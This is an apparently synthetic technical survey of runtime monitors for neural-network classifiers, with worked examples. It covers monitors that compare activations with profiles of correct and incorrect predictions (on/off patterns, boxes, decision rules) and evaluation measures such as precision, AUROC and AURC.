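# Runtime monitors that compare a classifier's inputs with profiles of correct and incorrect behaviour

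## What a runtime monitor does and how its mistakes are counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "ship" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "diseased" for a scan. It returns a class for every input, even when no class on the list is right. A runtime monitor is a smaller program that runs beside a classifier in use and decides, for each input, whether to trust the prediction. It flags the predictions it does not trust, which can then go to a person or to a slower and better model. The other predictions are accepted. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) traces it to the "reject option" in Chow's work on pattern recognition, where a system may decline to answer and the designer trades errors against refusals.

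Some monitors use profiles, which are summaries of the classifier's internal values or outputs on a set of inputs. Before deployment, the developer computes a correct profile from inputs that the classifier got right and an incorrect profile from inputs that it got wrong. The monitor flags a new input that resembles the incorrect profile more than the correct one.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) uses f(x) for the class that a classifier predicts for an input x, and Ω(x) for the true class. A prediction is a failure when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). A monitor outputs 1 to reject a prediction and 0 to accept it, so a perfect monitor would output 1 exactly when the prediction is a failure. Ω(x) is unknown at runtime, so every real monitor has to guess from other evidence whether a prediction is a failure.

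### Encoder, head and softmax confidence

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) divides the classifier into an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the input into an embedding, a list of activations (neuron outputs) at a late layer of the network. The head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In ResNet18, the image network in the case study, the embedding has 512 numbers and the head is a single linear layer, so each of the ten class scores is a weighted sum of those numbers. An error can start in either part. The encoder may give a truck an embedding that resembles those of ships, or the head may misclassify a truck that the encoder has represented well.

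The softmax function converts the scores s₁, …, s_C into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_C))

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 0, it is 94%. Doubling all three scores raises it to 99.7%, although the order of the classes does not change. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high-confidence errors to the fast-growing exponential function in softmax, since small additions to the scores can produce large changes in the probabilities.

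A runtime monitor cannot check a classifier's prediction directly. In ordinary runtime verification, engineers test a running program against a rule about its state, which they can usually measure. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that perception offers no such measurement, because the network itself has to determine whether, for example, a pedestrian is in front of the car. Errors can therefore be detected only indirectly. A second sensor may give a conflicting reading, the prediction may break a physical law or change implausibly from one video frame to the next, or the network's decision process may look abnormal. Only the check on the decision process is specific to neural networks, and comparing inputs with profiles is a check of this kind.

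A more accurate classifier could also serve as the check. Hu and colleagues mention CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, which got 98.79% of their test images right where ResNet18 got 96.73%. They consider it too heavy to run in deployment. (Where it is affordable, one might as well use it in place of the smaller network.)

A confidence of 95% does not mean a 95% chance of being right, so a classifier's own confidence is an imperfect shortcut for spotting its mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found an average softmax confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong. The average was 91% on images of random noise. Cheng and colleagues fed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, which classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Softmax confidence is still useful because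 wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel used that difference to build the baseline that later monitors have to beat.

Another reason to look further inside the network is geometric. In ViT-B/16, a common image classifier, the embedding has 768 numbers, and softmax confidence reduces them to one. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) observe that around any input, confidence changes fastest in a single direction, and a small step in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it leaves confidence unchanged to a first approximation. Two inputs can therefore have the same confidence but quite different embeddings. As Shin and Kim say, whether these 767 directions carry any information about errors has to be tested empirically.

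### Misclassified, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

People have built monitors to catch three things, and do not always distinguish between them. An ordinary misclassification is a wrong prediction on a familiar kind of input. The ResNet18 of Hu and colleagues made 163 of these on 5,000 test images, or 3.3%. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides these inputs into covariate shifts, where familiar objects appear in unfamiliar weather or through a different camera, and semantic shifts, where the content is new. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier err. When Hu and colleagues changed the pixels of their test images by at most 8/255 of the full range, the accuracy of the ResNet18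 fell to zero.

Out-of-distribution inputs and attacks make failures more likely but do not guarantee them. A classifier may well recognise a truck in fog even if its training images contained no fog, but if an object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, any answer is wrong. Attacks can also fail to cause errors. When Hu and colleagues ran a variant of the same attack that limits the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, the network stayed 96.3% accurate.

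Papers also disagree about how to classify adversarial inputs. Dario and colleagues count them among the errors inside the training distribution, whereas Dang and colleagues group them with new classes and covariate shifts as threats that arise in addition to in-distribution data. The choice affects how researchers grade monitors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate a "failure label", which marks wrong predictions, from an "outlier label", which marks inputs from a different distribution. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape of a breed missing from the training data. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape". A test based on the outlier label also counts it as a success when a monitor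 rejects a correct prediction on an unusual input or accepts a wrong prediction on a usual one.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that when a classifier's errors matter, a monitor should be graded on how well it detects them. Dang and colleagues adopt the same rule. Dario and colleagues insist on it for any monitor that uses the network's internal values, because an unusual activation may come from an unusual input or from the network's poor handling of a normal one, and the activation alone does not show which. The monitor should therefore flag the network's failures, whatever their cause.

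### The recipe in four steps

1. The developer collects labelled examples, preferably held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training the classifier.
2. The classifier predicts a class for each example, and the developer splits the examples by whether the prediction was right, often separately for each predicted class.
3. The developer summarises the internal values of each group. The summary may be an average, a set of ranges, a logical rule or something more elaborate, and here the methods differ most.
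4. In use, the monitor computes the same values for each new input, compares them with both summaries and flags the input if the incorrect profile is the better match.

For example, suppose a classifier has two classes, truck and ship, and an embedding of two numbers, x and y. Its head gives "truck" the score (x + y)/2 and "ship" the score 0. Of the held-out images it classified as trucks, two were trucks, with embeddings (4, 1) and (6, 1), and one was a ship, with embedding (2, 4). If each profile is the average of its embeddings, the correct profile is (5, 1) and the incorrect profile is (2, 4).

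Suppose a new image has the embedding (3, 3) and the classifier classifies it as a truck. Its distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 from the correct profile and √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 from the incorrect profile, so the monitor flags it. Softmax confidence would not have exposed the error, because it is 95% for both the new image and the misclassified ship, and 92% and 97% for the two real trucks. The head only adds x and y together, so confidence stays the same when y rises by as much as x falls. The correct and incorrect predictions in this invented example differ mainly by such a shift, though real failures are rarely so clearly separated from correct predictions.

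Not every monitor has two profiles and two verdicts. The tool in *Prophecy* (2025) has a third verdict, "uncertain", besides correct and incorrect. Other monitors have no incorrect profile and flag any input that lies too far from the correct one. Gogulapati, for instance, averages the embeddings of correctly classified images for each class and measures how far a new input lies from the average of its predicted class. Dario and colleagues likewise use only correct detections to build a monitor for a system that finds runways in images taken during landing.

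Leaving out the incorrect profile is attractive partly because failures are scarce. In Gogulapati's reference set of 1,000 images, the classifier got 931 right and 69 wrong. Hu and colleagues used both profiles. They built the incorrect ones from three quarters of the classifier's 163 errors, roughly 120 images across ten classes, and acknowledge that the shortage made the profiles less precise. The shortage gets worse as classifiers improve, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

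### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

A monitor can make a mistake by accepting a wrong prediction (a missed failure) or by flagging a correct one (a false alarm). Three rates describe these mistakes. The detection rate d, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate a, also called the false positive rate, is the share of correct predictions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are failures.

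Precision looks like a property of the monitor, but it depends just as much on the classifier. Let e be the classifier's error rate and N the number of inputs. There are e·N failures, of which the monitor flags d·e·N. There are (1−e)·N correct predictions, of which it flags a·(1−e)·N. Dividing the flagged failures by everything flagged, and cancelling N, gives

precision = d·e / (d·e + a·(1−e))

Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of inputs, and the monitor catches 80% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. For 1,000 inputs the counts are:

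| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct predictions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40/135, or about 30%, so about seven alarms in ten are false. On a classifier that errs on 20% of inputs, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 67%. The difference arises because the ratio of true to false alarms equals (d/a) · (e/(1−e)), which here is 8 × 1/19, or 40 to 95. The monitor determines d/a, but e/(1−e) shrinks as the classifier improves. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.2% for half of the alarms to be true.

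The monitor can still be useful despite its low precision. Only 10 of the 865 predictions it accepts are wrong, an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% without the monitor. Whether that gain justifies 95 needless interruptions depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and therefore on where the operator sets the threshold.

A monitor should not be judged by its plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which its verdict is right. On the test set of Hu and colleagues, where the classifier errs on 3.3% of images, a monitor that never flags anything is right 96.7% of the time. The monitor from the table, which detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of correct predictions, is right only about 90% of the time, because its false alarms (about 480 on 4,837 correct predictions) far outnumber the 130 or so failures it catches. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that when one outcome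 is much more common than the other, always guessing the common one scores well.

### AUROC and AURC

Most monitors compute a continuous suspicion score, such as the difference between the two distances in the toy case, and flag an input when the score exceeds a threshold. Two summary measures can be used to evaluate the score before a threshold is chosen.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct predictions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a failure with a correct prediction, and the failure has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

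AUROC does not depend on the classifier's error rate, because it compares failures with correct predictions pair by pair. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC but poor precision. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, the classifier erred on 1.7% of inputs. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is roughly the precision averaged over all detection rates, was only 48%.

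AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, starts from the predictions that the monitor would accept. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted and risk is the error rate among them. In the discrete version that Gogulapati uses, one ranks the N predictions from least to most suspicious, computes the error rate R_k among the first k, and averages:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A lower score is better. The five predictions above are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, so the running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to a score of 0.20. A perfect ranking would put both failures last and score 0.13. Even a perfect monitor cannot reach zero here, because all the classifier's errors count at full coverage. Shin and Kim therefore subtract the best achievable score and report the excess, here about 0.07. However, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming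 Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, cite evidence that the excess still varies with the classifier's accuracy.

Traub and colleagues also object that AURC gives too much weight to failures with high confidence, and the toy ranking supports their objection. A failure in the least suspicious of the five places enters all five running error rates and adds 0.46 to the total, while a failure in the most suspicious place adds 0.04. Their alternative divides the number of accepted failures by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, which reduces the 0.46 to 0.20 and leaves the 0.04 unchanged.

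Jaeger and colleagues nevertheless recommend AURC over AUROC, because some methods retrain the classifier, which changes the set of failures. A method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors were easy to spot. A profile monitor like the one in the recipe does not change the classifier. When two such monitors are tested on the same classifier and data, the failures are therefore the same, and any difference in AURC comes from how the monitors rank the predictions.

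## Boxes drawn around the neuron values of correct and wrong predictions

The simplest profile is a record of the neuron values from the classifier's correct predictions. A monitor can flag any input whose values fall outside this record. The earliest monitors of this kind stored only these values. A later one added a record for wrong predictions, but this changed its verdicts less than one might expect.

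### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron is on or off. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. A neuron is recorded as 1 if its output is above 0 and as 0 otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a string of 40 bits for each image. The monitored layer should be close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features.

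After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all images that the network classified correctly. In use, the monitor flags a new input if its pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

The monitor accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions (a Hamming distance of at most γ). If the stored pattern is 001, then γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. Exact matching would be too strict, because forty bits allow about a trillion patterns and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

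Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store the enlarged set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no questions. A lookup takes time proportional to the number of neurons, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For wide layers, Cheng and colleagues therefore monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class. In the layer just before the output, a neuron's effect is the weight that connects it to that score.

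The developer chooses γ on labelled validation images, raising it until a flagged input is reasonably likely to be an error. The table below gives the results on MNIST, where the network erred on 1.19% of the validation images. The first two result columns are the published figures, and the last two are calculated from them and the error rate.

| γ | Inputs flagged | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
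|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise the last row, where the monitor rarely interrupts and almost a third of its alarms are for real errors. But it also misses 84% of the errors at that setting.

Their best-known result is for a network that classifies German traffic signs into 43 types and misclassifies 3.27% of the validation images. They built a monitor for the stop sign only, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. At γ = 3, the monitor flagged 4.58% of inputs, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those.

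A precision above one half is impressive for such an accurate network, but the sample appears to be very small. The percentages at all four settings of γ fit a set of 240 images. If the set was that size, the monitor flagged 79 images at γ = 0, of which 8 were errors, and 11 images at γ = 3, of which 6 were errors. Raising γ from 0 to 3 would then have removed 66 false alarms and lost only two errors. That is a good trade, but six errors on one sign are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on the other 42.

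If the monitor flags a pattern, no correctly classified training image of that class had that pattern or one within distance γ. Statistical scores offer no such guarantee, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka expect it to help with safety certification. However, a flagged prediction may still be right. At every setting, more than two thirds of the flagged digits were classified correctly.

### Boxes around correct predictions

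An on/off pattern discards the strength of each activation, so 0.1 and 10 look the same. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep this information by storing the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These ranges define what they call a box, which is a rectangle for two neurons and its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. A box for d neurons takes 2d numbers to store and at most 2d comparisons to check. Boxes also work for neurons other than ReLU.

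A single box per class is often too large. If the activations of a class form two separate groups, the box also covers the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class's activations into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres, and draw one box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside any box of the predicted class. When several layers have boxes, the input must pass this test in each of them.

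Only correctly classified training inputs are used to build the boxes. In a footnote, Henzinger and colleagues mention experiments in which leaving out the misclassified inputs reduced the number of misses. This is probably because misclassified inputs have unusual activations, which stretch the boxes into regions where the network is unreliable.

Checking inputs against boxes is fast. On MNIST, the box monitor covered four layers, with 283 neurons according to the slides by Henzinger and colleagues, and checked 10,000 test images in about 2 seconds. An on/off monitor took 17 seconds on a single layer of 40 neurons, and on a layer of 84 neurons it ran out of 8 GB of memory during construction. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the on/off monitor, but the clustering beforehand took another 159 seconds.

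Boxes did at least as well as other shapes. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have different ranges. "Octagons", which are boxes with diagonal cuts between each pair of neurons, fit the data more tightly than boxes. But boxes on four layers detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

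Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor mainly on unknown classes, by training a network on some of the classes in a dataset and then showing it test images from all of them. In one variant, they also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, but often barely changed the number of unknown inputs detected. The false alarms therefore came mostly from correct predictions that lay slightly outside boxes built from too little data.

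One way to reduce false alarms is to widen the boxes. For a digit network with five known and five unknown classes, widening every box by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. For the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and widened the boxes by 10%.

A threshold on softmax confidence is equivalent to one box per class at the output layer, where the probability of the predicted class must lie between the threshold and 1 and the other probabilities can take any value. Henzinger and colleagues tried combining their boxes with such a threshold but found no combination better than the boxes alone.

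A box monitor accepts everything inside a box, so it can miss errors there. For example, a truck with an embedding typical of ships will probably lie inside a ship box, and the monitor will accept the error. In their slides, Henzinger and colleagues list rejecting points inside boxes as future work. An incorrect profile might help by marking the parts of a box where errors have occurred.

### A second set of boxes for wrong predictions

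Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, add such a profile. They build a separate monitor for each class at each chosen layer:

1. Run the labelled training inputs through the network, and record the activations at the layer and the predicted class.
2. For each class, collect the activations of the inputs that the network correctly assigned to it. Collect separately the activations of the inputs that the network assigned to it by mistake.
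3. Divide each collection into clusters with k-means.
4. Store the smallest and largest value of every neuron in each cluster.

The incorrect boxes for "ship" thus come from trucks and other objects that the network classified as ships, not from ships that it misclassified, because the monitor has access only to the predicted class at runtime. When the network predicts "ship", the monitor compares the new activations with the correct and incorrect boxes for "ship" and returns one of three verdicts.

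| Inside a correct box? | Inside an incorrect box? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| No | Yes | Reject |
| No | No | Reject |

The tool in *Prophecy* uses decision rules instead of boxes. It also returns "uncertain", but only when an input satisfies as many rules for correct behaviour as for incorrect behaviour.

### A worked example with two neurons

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. Its eight training examples give the following hidden values:

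| True class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 2 |

The monitor for class 1 uses the six examples that the network assigned to class 1. Four of these predictions are correct and form two clusters, one near the origin and one further out. The two wrong predictions form a single cluster. This gives three boxes:

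- the first correct box, with neuron 1 from 0.08 to 0.18 and neuron 2 from 0.06 to 0.16;
- the second correct box, with neuron 1 from 0.70 to 0.80 and neuron 2 from 0.60 to 0.70;
- the incorrect box, with neuron 1 from 0.29 to 0.39 and neuron 2 from 0.28 to 0.38.

(The boxes that Wu and colleagues print differ slightly, because they use the output values from their table instead of the hidden values. The verdicts are the same either way.)

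The network assigns two new inputs to class 1. The input (0.15, 0.1) produces the hidden values (0.14, 0.13), which lie inside the first correct box and outside the incorrect one, so the monitor accepts the prediction. The input (0.6, 0.5) produces (0.58, 0.56), which lie outside all three boxes, so the monitor rejects the prediction.

The rejected point is closer to the nearest correct box than to the incorrect box (about 0.13 versus 0.26), so a monitor that used the closer profile would have accepted it. Wu and colleagues' monitor rejects it simply because it lies outside the correct boxes.

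Without clustering, a single box around all four correct predictions would run from 0.08 to 0.80 for neuron 1 and from 0.06 to 0.70 for neuron 2. It would contain the point (0.58, 0.56), which the monitor would then accept. It would also contain the whole incorrect box, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for both misclassified training examples instead of rejecting them.

### How many clusters to use

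A parameter τ between 0 and 1 controls the number of clusters. The algorithm begins with one cluster and measures its inertia, which is the sum of the squared distances between the points and their cluster's centre. It then compares the result for k clusters with that for k + 1, and stops at k when

1 − inertia(k+1) / inertia(k) < τ

A smaller τ therefore produces more, smaller boxes. In the example, the four correct predictions have an inertia of 0.696 as one cluster and 0.02 as two, an improvement of 97%. A third cluster lowers the inertia to 0.01, an improvement of 50%. With τ = 0.6, the algorithm accepts only the first split and ends with two clusters.

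With τ = 0.4, the clustering would continue until every point had its own cluster. Each box would then be a single point, and the monitor would reject any new input that did not exactly match a training example. Wu and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting and about the extra computation needed to check many boxes.

To help choose τ, they introduce a measure called clustering coverage, which estimates how much of the single large box the smaller boxes fill. They divide each side of the large box into as many equal intervals as there are data points, which creates a grid of cells. The coverage is the share of cells that at least one small box touches. They call a box with such a grid a "box with a resolution".

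The example has five points. Three are on the left, at (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and two at the lower right, at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 horizontally and from 0.2 to 1.0 vertically. Dividing each side into five equal intervals gives 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high.

The three points on the left form one cluster, whose box spans 0.1 to 0.2 horizontally and 0.5 to 1.0 vertically. This box lies in the first column and touches the upper four rows, so it covers 4 cells. The box around the other two points spans 0.6 to 1.0 horizontally and 0.2 to 0.3 vertically. It touches the last three columns of the bottom row, so it covers 3 cells. The coverage is (4 + 3)/25 = 0.28.

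The coverage value depends on the grid. The two small boxes occupy only 12.5% of the large box's area, but a cell counts in full even when a box touches only part of it. Coverage is therefore most useful for comparing different values of τ on the same data.

A real layer has too many cells to list. With 6,000 training images in a class and ten neurons, there would be 6,000¹⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁷. However, the number of cells under one box is the product of the numbers of intervals it touches along each neuron's axis. Adding these products for all boxes gives an upper bound on the coverage, and then subtracting the cells shared by each pair of boxes gives a lower bound. In the MNIST experiments, the two bounds differed by less than 0.1%.

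Coverage hardly changed when τ was close to 0 or 1, so Wu and colleagues use a binary search to find the interval where it does change, and tune τ within it. While tuning, they also count the "uncertain" verdicts. If there are many, either the boxes are too coarse, which smaller boxes can fix, or the network produces similar activations for correct and wrong predictions, in which case smaller boxes won't help.

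### The limited role of the incorrect boxes

The verdict table shows that incorrect boxes have little effect on the verdict at runtime. The monitor rejects any input that lies outside every correct box, whether or not it lies in an incorrect one. If an input lies inside a correct box, an incorrect box can change the verdict only from "accept" to "uncertain". In the two-neuron example, the point (0.35, 0.33) lies in the incorrect box, but the monitor would reject it even without that box.

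Incorrect boxes therefore matter only where they overlap with correct ones, which is where the monitor returns "uncertain". If the operator treats "uncertain" as "accept", the incorrect boxes have no effect. If the operator treats it as "reject", the monitor can catch failures inside the correct boxes, but it also flags every correct prediction in the overlap.

Wu and colleagues' performance measures do not capture this potential benefit, because only "reject" counts as an alarm in their precision and recall (the detection rate). Moving a prediction from "accept" to "uncertain" changes neither figure, whether the prediction is correct or wrong. For any given set of correct boxes, precision and recall are therefore the same with and without the incorrect boxes.

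Wu and colleagues report better scores than the method of Henzinger and colleagues, but the improvement must come from the boxes around correct predictions. Henzinger and colleagues use one τ for all classes and layers, whereas Wu and colleagues choose a separate value for each class and layer. They found that this could always raise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They do not mention a separate dataset for choosing the values. If they chose them on the test images, separate values could hardly score worse than a single τ, because using the same τ everywhere was among the options.

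During development, the incorrect boxes can still help developers decide when to make the correct boxes smaller, based on the number of "uncertain" verdicts. Wu and colleagues recommend reducing τ and checking whether that number reaches zero. Once it does, the incorrect boxes no longer change any verdict on the test data, and they have influenced the final monitor only through the choice of τ.

### Tests on digits and clothing

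In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues monitored a digit classifier that was 99.76% accurate on the MNIST training set and 99.24% accurate on the test set. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, the last four layers and twelve values of τ. Building them took 2,473 seconds on a laptop, or about five seconds each, and testing them took 85 seconds.

The test data consisted of 10,000 known inputs (the MNIST test digits) and 10,000 unknown inputs (pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST test set). A good monitor should accept the correctly classified digits and reject everything else.

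Wu and colleagues give detailed results for the 120 monitors at the output layer. These raised very few false alarms but missed many abnormal inputs because the boxes were too coarse. Smaller boxes caught many more abnormal inputs. In most cases, the monitors began to accept fewer correct digits only when τ dropped below about 0.1, so the boxes could be made considerably smaller before false alarms became a problem. Changing τ had no effect on the monitors for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9.

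The monitors gave few "uncertain" verdicts, and in most cases a small τ eliminated them. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network separates correct from wrong predictions well. They add that the boxes may also have become too small to be meaningful, since a cluster can shrink to a single example.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST. Coarse boxes produced many "uncertain" verdicts, which disappeared with finer boxes. The best layer for digits was the output layer, but for clothing the fourth-to-last layer usually performed better than the three after it. They know of no rule that predicts the best layer, so a developer has to test several.

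These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary misclassifications. At 99.24% accuracy, the network misclassified only about 76 of the 10,000 test digits, whereas the test also included 10,000 pictures of clothing. A monitor could reject every item of clothing, miss every misclassified digit and still have a detection rate above 99%. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's test of their on/off monitor was more relevant because all the validation images belonged to known classes. Dario and colleagues draw the same distinction in their review. They list box monitors among the detectors of unfamiliar data but cite the on/off monitor as one evaluated on the network's errors.

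Images of clothing are also an easy test of whether a monitor can detect unknown inputs to a digit classifier. The 2023 survey by Cheng and colleagues uses the same two datasets for its illustrations, and describes its own use of Fashion-MNIST as an example of how not to collect test data.

The incorrect profiles were also built from few examples. A training accuracy of 99.76% on 60,000 images leaves about 144 errors, or roughly 14 for each of the ten predicted classes. Wu and colleagues say that a monitor is unreliable if its boxes are built from too little data to be representative. Held-out digits would yield about three times as many errors per image, since the error rate was 0.76% on the test set and 0.24% on the training set.

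A box drawn around 14 examples fares badly, as a simple calculation for one neuron shows. If a fifteenth value is drawn from the same distribution as the first 14, it is equally likely to have any rank among the fifteen. It falls outside the earlier range only if it is the smallest or the largest, so the chance that it falls inside is 13/15, or 87%.

A new example falls inside a box only if every neuron's value is within the box's range for that neuron. If ten neurons varied independently, a new error would have a (13/15)¹⁰, or about 24%, chance of falling inside the small incorrect box. With 40 neurons, the chance would be 0.3%. For a correct box built from 6,000 examples, the chances for a new correct prediction would be 99.7% and 98.7%. Real neurons do not vary independently, so the true chances for the small box are probably higher. Even so, a box built from so few errors is likely to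 miss most new errors of the same kind. This may partly explain why there are almost no "uncertain" verdicts.

### Later box monitors

Wrong predictions can also help set the limits of the correct profile. The 2023 survey by Cheng and colleagues describes one such method, which Yan, Chen and colleagues published in 2022. For each class, the method selects neurons whose values before the activation function are always positive or always negative. It then gives each selected neuron an upper or lower bound, chosen to exclude the influence of values from wrong predictions in the training set. At runtime, the monitor flags an input if too many neurons violate their bounds.

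This gives the errors a more direct role than in Wu and colleagues' monitor. An error can narrow the range of values that the monitor accepts, so that it rejects an input it would otherwise have accepted.

Counting violations also makes a monitor less strict. An ordinary box rejects an input if even one neuron is slightly out of range, which happens by chance more often as the monitor checks more neurons. The survey mentions two other ways to loosen the limits. One adds a small margin to both ends of each range. The other, by Hashemi and colleagues, replaces the smallest and largest values with a band around each neuron's average and allows a fixed number of violations.

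Recent work has extended boxes to larger models, mostly to detect unfamiliar inputs. *LoRA-BAM*, a 2025 paper, filters inputs to fine-tuned language models with boxes over the LoRA layers, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train during fine-tuning.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn the verdict into a score. For each cluster of the predicted class, they count how many of the new input's values lie outside the box, and they take the smallest count as the suspicion score:

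score(x) = min over clusters c of (number of values of x outside the box of c)

In the two-neuron example, the rejected point (0.58, 0.56) lies outside both ranges of both correct boxes, so it scores 2. A point at (0.75, 0.55) lies outside only one range of the second correct box, so it scores 1. The operator can choose a score threshold without rebuilding the boxes.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also adapt the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same filter at many positions in an image. Monitoring every position would take too many variables and make the monitor sensitive to small shifts of the object. Instead, they record each filter's smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is active. They cluster using only the shares, since clustering works poorly with very many variables, but they draw the boxes using all three numbers and the values of the layer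 just before the class scores.

They do not build boxes for incorrect predictions. They regard misclassified training examples as possible noise and suggest that developers may leave them out, along with examples classified with low confidence. Their experiments measure how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Like the original boxes, the count misses ordinary misclassifications that fall inside a correct box, because every input there scores 0.

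## Decision rules that separate correct from wrong predictions

Prophecy uses both correct and wrong predictions to place its boundaries where they best separate the two. It does this with a decision tree, a standard method that sorts examples through a series of yes/no tests. In Wu and colleagues' box monitor, by contrast, wrong predictions don't affect where a correct box ends.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as a way to explain networks and prove facts about them, and mentioned monitoring only as a possible future use. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use it to predict whether a classifier is right. *Prophecy* describes the version that the method's developers released as a tool in 2025.

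### From labelled examples to rules

The developer records the classifier's activations on labelled examples at one layer, usually a late one, and marks each example 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. A decision-tree algorithm then looks for a test on a single neuron that splits the examples into two groups, each with a less even mix of 1s and 0s. It splits those groups in the same way until each group contains only 1s or only 0s, or no test can divide it further.

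A path from the first test to a final group is a list of conditions on neurons. The path is pure if all the training examples in the final group have the same label. Prophecy turns pure paths into rules and discards the others.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a small network and five inputs. The table gives the outputs of the two neurons in its first hidden layer.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Predicted class |
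|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The tree predicts which class the network will output. If the true class of all five inputs is class 1, the network is right on the first three and wrong on the last two, so the same tree also predicts whether the network is right.

The 2019 version tests only whether a neuron is on or off. In the example, the tree starts with neuron 1, which is off only for (0, 1). That gives a pure path for wrong predictions. When neuron 1 is on, the tree tests neuron 2, which is off for (0, −1) and (1, −1). The network is right on both, so this path becomes a rule:

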